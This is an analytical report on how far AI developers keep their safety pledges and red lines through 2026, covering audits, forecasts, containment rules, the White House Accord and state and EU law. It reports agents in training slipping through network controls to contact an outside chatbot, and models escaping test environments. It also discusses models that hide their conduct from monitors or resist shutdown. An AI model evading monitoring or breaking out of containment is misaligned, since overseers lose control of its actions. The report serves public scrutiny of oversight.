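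The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

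These grades measure the experts' opinion of a company's safety work as a whole. Anthropic came first even though the index recommends that it reverse its retreat from the promise to pause, so a good grade doesn't mean a company has kept its promises. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, two months before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra.

The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the developers that weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The table above counts Meta's promise as untested. Changing it to "narrowed" would raise the main estimate from 55% to 57%.

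The institute also campaigns, and it published the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share the institute's concerns. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel backed the complaint that OpenAI had broken its own framework.

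The institute's views also affect the choice of indicators. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could lose marks for not endorsing the call even if it had never promised to support such a ban. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish open models. Anyone can still check the findings about withdrawn promises against the companies' published policies, but the grades depend much more on the reviewers' judgement.

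A third audit covers an election agreement that 27 AI and social media companies signed in February 2024. They made eight commitments, such as detecting deceptive AI-generated material and teaching voters to recognise it. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the companies' replies to a senator, their reports on the agreement's website and their answers to the centre's own questions. It rated each commitment as met, partly met, or either not reported or showing no progress, and exempted companies from commitments that did not apply to their products.

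On average, companies' reports addressed 66.4% of the commitments. Twelve of the 27 companies answered the centre's own questions, and only six took part on all three occasions. The centre did not check what companies told it, so even a rating of "met" reflects a company's account of itself. The 66.4% measures how fully companies reported, so a firm that did excellent work but ignored the questions would have scored badly.

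None of the three audits measures how often developers abstain from a step they promised not to take. Researchers could measure this by collecting every "we will not" in developers' policies on a given day, then checking several years later whether each one was kept. The list would include promises that nobody writes about, which are the most likely to be missing from the 20 above.

### What forecasters expected

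Odds published in advance avoid a different problem, which is that failures look inevitable afterwards. In 2025, 85 Metaculus users gave a combined 2.5% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026 (Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024)). By autumn the figure was 0.1%, and no such pause has come to light. In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave a 10% chance that at least three leading developers would jointly commit to limit their AI's abilities by the end of the year (Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023)). The developers made no such commitment.

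A forecaster could give low odds on a pause without expecting developers to break their promises. Someone could trust Anthropic to honour its 2023 policy and still expect no pause, because Anthropic might have its safeguards ready in time.

Forecasters did worse in 2026. In June, traders on the Kalshi exchange gave a 13% chance that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI would pause any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027 (Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*). Kalshi counts a pause on a single model, so OpenAI's August announcement appears to meet the terms. About a year and a half earlier, traders in a market listed beside Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* had given a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause AI capabilities research before 2027.

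Traders may have overestimated the chance that Anthropic would pause training in October. On 10 October, the day after Anthropic reported Claude's unintended actions on real websites, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a pause by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic is not known to have paused training that month. This is weak evidence that the traders were wrong, since events with a 40% chance usually don't happen.

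Forecasters also doubt that AI developers will make new promises. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast for *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* was 10%, down from 22% the previous autumn.

The prediction market closest to the table's subject concerned Anthropic's two military limits. In early March 2026, just after the Pentagon's deadline, Manifold users trading on *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) gave a 7% chance that Anthropic would agree to "all lawful use" by 1 July. The estimate rose to 12% later that month, and Anthropic did not agree.

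At the average rate for the 14 pledges, 0.088 a year, the chance of failure over those four months would have been about 3%. Manifold's users bet with play money, but they had good reason to estimate a higher chance, because few pledges in the table ever faced a government ultimatum. The estimate still shouldn't have been much higher, because Anthropic had already refused once, even though refusing did it great harm.

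## How much to trust the red lines of late 2026

Anthropic has already kept its two military limits under heavy pressure, so they deserve more trust than most of the red lines developers state today. Developers' rules for the most dangerous models are harder to trust, because obeying one could mean a long delay and the developer decides when it applies. Companies will probably keep the promises in the White House Accord of September 2026, which take little effort to keep and are fairly easy to check, but these promises restrain them very little.

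A typical new pledge has a 26% chance of failing within a year if the failure rate since mid-2023, about 0.3 a year, continues. A particular red line may be more or less likely to fail, depending mainly on what the developer would have to give up to keep it.

### The limits now in force

| Red line | Date of current wording | What the developer has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's military limits | July 2025, restated February 2026 | No use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons |
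| OpenAI's military limits | February 2026, amended in March | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions |
| OpenAI's Critical level | April 2025 | No further development of a Critical model without adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | April 2026 | Plans to reduce severe risks when a model reaches one of these levels |
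| Anthropic's capability thresholds | July 2026 | Safeguards recommended to the whole industry, and regular reports on its own risks |
| OpenAI's containment and halting rules | November 2026 | Frontier training without live internet access, and a halt within 35 seconds of an order |
| OpenAI's safety cases | September 2026 | Work towards evidence-based safety arguments for frontier training |
| Microsoft's pause | February 2025 | A pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce |
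| White House Accord | September 2026, with dates added in December | Internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and oversight by independent directors |

OpenAI describes its highest thresholds most fully in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In biology, it reaches the top tier if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use connected equipment to carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon.

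The top tier for loss of control is harder to apply. A model reaches it if it outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides its conduct so well that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. But if monitoring can't detect the behaviour, tests may not show that a model has reached the tier. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

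Google defines its critical levels as those at which a model without extra protections "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). It has published four versions of its framework in 23 months, according to Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the latest version an improvement, partly because its security standard is stricter. It also finds that the new governance section is thin and that there is little accountability to anyone outside Google.

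Anthropic reached version 3.4 of its scaling policy on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. The policy's thresholds include AI that could automate the work of large teams of leading researchers. But Anthropic could continue without the recommended safeguards for such systems and still comply with most of the policy.

Microsoft made a broader commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework, promising to pause development and deployment if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in December 2025 that the company would stop developing a system that might escape human control. Microsoft decides for itself whether either condition has been met, and neither is known to have been met.

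### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not limited to machines that outperform people.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks these controls and an independent auditor assesses them. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

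The accord contained no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three for 31 December: form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have held a directors' committee meeting.

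These dates make the accord easier to score, but a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything, and nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish. The promise about the directors' meeting is also hard to break because it uses the word "aim".

Most of the accord covers actions developers should take rather than ones they should avoid. Its closest thing to a red line is the requirement that models not break into other systems, but no developer can guarantee this. Before signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

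Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and his administration announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start."

The accord is unusual because it commits several competitors to the same measures, which weakens the excuse that rivals are doing less. But Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign. The government also has mixed interests as an overseer. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, negotiated for the Pentagon when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

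### Rating OpenAI's rule on internet access

OpenAI announced on 18 November that it trains its frontier models without live internet access. It would cross this line if it chose to give a frontier model live access during training. As before, it would not count if the model escaped.

The rule covers less than it may seem to. The fullest news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Once staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk.

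Keeping the rule is a moderate burden that is likely to grow. OpenAI sells agents that search the web, but it must now train them without using the live web. A competitor that does use it might produce a better agent. Even before the November announcement, OpenAI reported that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

No rival is known to have made the same commitment. Anthropic's suspension of live access applies to its internal evaluations, which are a different stage of development.

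Outsiders are also unlikely to see a breach, because they cannot inspect OpenAI's research network. They depend on the company's disclosures, which have sometimes been detailed. Any employee may propose that OpenAI publish an incident, but if staff disagree, a group of the company's leaders decides.

One disclosure was detailed enough to test another of OpenAI's rules. On 20 September, agents in training used a gap in the network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

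If this was the most serious kind of alert, staff took about five times as long as the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed in August. OpenAI's new control system can stop a model within 35 seconds of an order, and it stops frontier models if the system itself fails, but neither feature shortens the time people take to give the order.

The November rule has little support in law. In its legal framework, OpenAI lists isolated environments "with restricted egress by default" (limited outgoing connections) among its protections for unreleased models. A restricted environment need not be fully offline, so OpenAI could probably reconnect some training without departing from that document. It can also change the November rule on its own.

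The rule is more likely to hold while the Hugging Face breach is still fresh in people's minds. The breach has already led to a class-action lawsuit, and a similar accident after OpenAI had relaxed its controls would look much worse. This roughly offsets the rule's growing cost and the lack of outside checks, so the average estimate of about a one in four chance that the rule fails within a year seems reasonable. Over five years, the rule is more likely than not to change.

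### How the other red lines compare

| Red line | Cost of keeping it | Does it bind rivals? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Legal or contractual force | Who may change it? | Prospects for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's military limits | Already very high; the worst may be over | No | A concession, probably; misuse by a customer, no | Contract, where Claude is still in use | Anthropic and its customer | Better than average |
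| OpenAI's military limits | High if the Pentagon asks for more | No | Hardly | Contract, with weaker wording than the red lines | OpenAI and the Pentagon | About average |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Weeks of delay so far, possibly much more | Only by their own rules | Partly | Doubtful | OpenAI's leaders | Worse than average; a rewrite is under way |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Potentially high | Only by their own rules | Hardly | Probably some | Google | Worse than average |
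| Anthropic's thresholds | Low, since they mostly recommend | No | Missing reports, yes; hidden dangers, no | Very little | Anthropic | Easy to keep, but likely to change |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Moderate | No | Only if OpenAI publishes them | None | OpenAI | Too loose to score |
| Microsoft's pause | Potentially very high | Only by their own rules | Hardly | Probably little | Microsoft | Probably untested |
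| White House Accord | Low | The six signatories | A missed deadline, probably; poor controls, no | None | The signatories and the White House | Better than average |

These ratings give the most weight to cost because it explained past outcomes better than the other factors did. They are judgements, and anyone who expects the Pentagon to put new pressure on Anthropic soon should rate its limits lower.

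Of the red lines, limits on military use have the least support from competitors. In May 2026 eight leading AI companies agreed to supply their technology for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If one company refuses, the Pentagon can therefore switch to another, as it did with Anthropic.

Contracts also help the public less than they help their signatories. Many of the Pentagon contract documents that Biddle obtained are heavily redacted. The set includes a contract for OpenAI's classified work, but in September he was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts. Without those documents, outsiders must rely on what each company chooses to publish.

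A more immediate problem with OpenAI's Critical level is that the company is rewriting the framework that contains it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that much of the framework dates from 2023, when such dangers were still theoretical. The new version could be stricter, since OpenAI promised in August an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. But the company now sells a Critical model, so it has more to lose from a strict rule.

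OpenAI's safety cases are at an earlier stage. The company wrote in September that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which leaves no clear line to cross. Its November rules allow it to halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, but OpenAI also sets the standard for that evidence.

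### What the law adds

Three sets of rules turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

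New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess severe risks, report on their models to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign but is still subject to the Act.

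The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. A company of that size could face a fine of nearly $600 million, about 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

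A large fine matters only if the promise people care about is in the document the law covers. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is the document that satisfies California's law, and it keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. The duty to protect a Critical model during development is in the Preparedness Framework, while the Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models OpenAI has already released. So California might have been unable to enforce the rule that required OpenAI to slow work on Astra in August.

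California also lets companies rewrite their frameworks. Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing a model that can automate major cyberattacks. Releasing one would break the law, but the developer could avoid breaking that rule by deleting it the day before the release. It would have 30 days from the change to publish the new text and its reasons, so the public might not learn of the change until four weeks after the release.

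OpenAI accepts the same 30-day limit in its framework. Its lawyers oversee changes, and it presents important ones to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", with no stated requirement that the committee consent. European officials have more leverage, because they can question whether a weaker framework still meets the code. But the code leaves it to developers to propose which risks are acceptable.

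Ordinary law can matter even where a company has promised nothing. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach rely partly on a California law against unauthorised computer access, and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. If they win, developers will have a financial reason to contain their models, and they will not be able to remove it by editing a policy.

### If red lines are worth little without enforcement

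People who know this record draw different conclusions from it. Gallagher argues that companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance will converge on the weakest rules. On this view, the White House Accord's auditors won't solve the problem. An auditor checking Anthropic's conduct against the thin document it wrote for California would probably find that the company complied.

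Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, makes a related case for legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete. Financial auditing is one possible model. An expert body, not the public companies being audited, writes the accounting standards that auditors apply, and a federal regulator oversees that body.

This argument is strongest for the rules on the most dangerous models, where a developer could gain the most by underestimating the risk. It goes too far if it means unenforced promises never matter, since Anthropic kept its military limits even while the government was punishing it for them.

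A regulator who accepts the argument should set minimum standards, license independent auditors and get the power to stop a release. A customer should ignore published policies and rely on its own safeguards and on contract terms with penalties. An employee should not take or keep a job because of a promise the company can withdraw, and should support laws that protect people who report danger.

### If red lines raise the cost of crossing them

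A published promise can influence a company even if no court will enforce it. Staff can quote it in meetings, journalists can compare it with events, and watchdogs can file complaints. The new dates in the accord are a small example. Before December, a company without an outside auditor could say it was still working on it, but from January anyone will be able to see that the company is late.

The effect depends on people being able to see what the company does. xAI's experience may lead developers to publish less, and governments can add to the secrecy. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the confidential framework that federal officials use to review new models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

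A regulator's priority is then to make promises precise and changes visible. It could require developers to keep old versions of their rules online and give 90 days' notice before weakening a rule. OpenAI put Astra on sale much less than 90 days after its first warning, so under this requirement it could not have loosened a rule in time for that release. Stricter rules could still take effect at once, so developers could respond to new dangers.

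Customers should prefer a supplier whose limits are specific enough to check, and copy the wording of those limits into the contract so that later edits don't change the agreed terms. Employees may be the first to see a breach. They should keep a record of what the company promised, report breaches internally, and go to the authorities if that fails. These steps suit the accord and the military limits better than they suit rules that depend on tests only the developer can run.

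### If red lines should change with the evidence

Anthropic presented version 3.0 of its scaling policy as the result of more than two years of experience. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments, too, establish safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable. The policy writer Dean Ball has similarly defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for officials to decide on the best technical standards in advance.

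OpenAI's decision to take frontier training offline fits this view well, because a rigid framework from 2023 would not have required it. But developers choose which evidence to act on, and they profit when they relax a rule.

A regulator who takes this view should leave technical thresholds out of the law and require developers to give independent reviewers the evidence for each change, including evidence that points towards a stricter rule. A customer should treat each new version as a change to the product, check whether it still meets their needs, and negotiate a right to leave if it does not. An employee should ask managers to write down, before the next model is ready, which test results would make the company tighten its rules and which would justify relaxing them.
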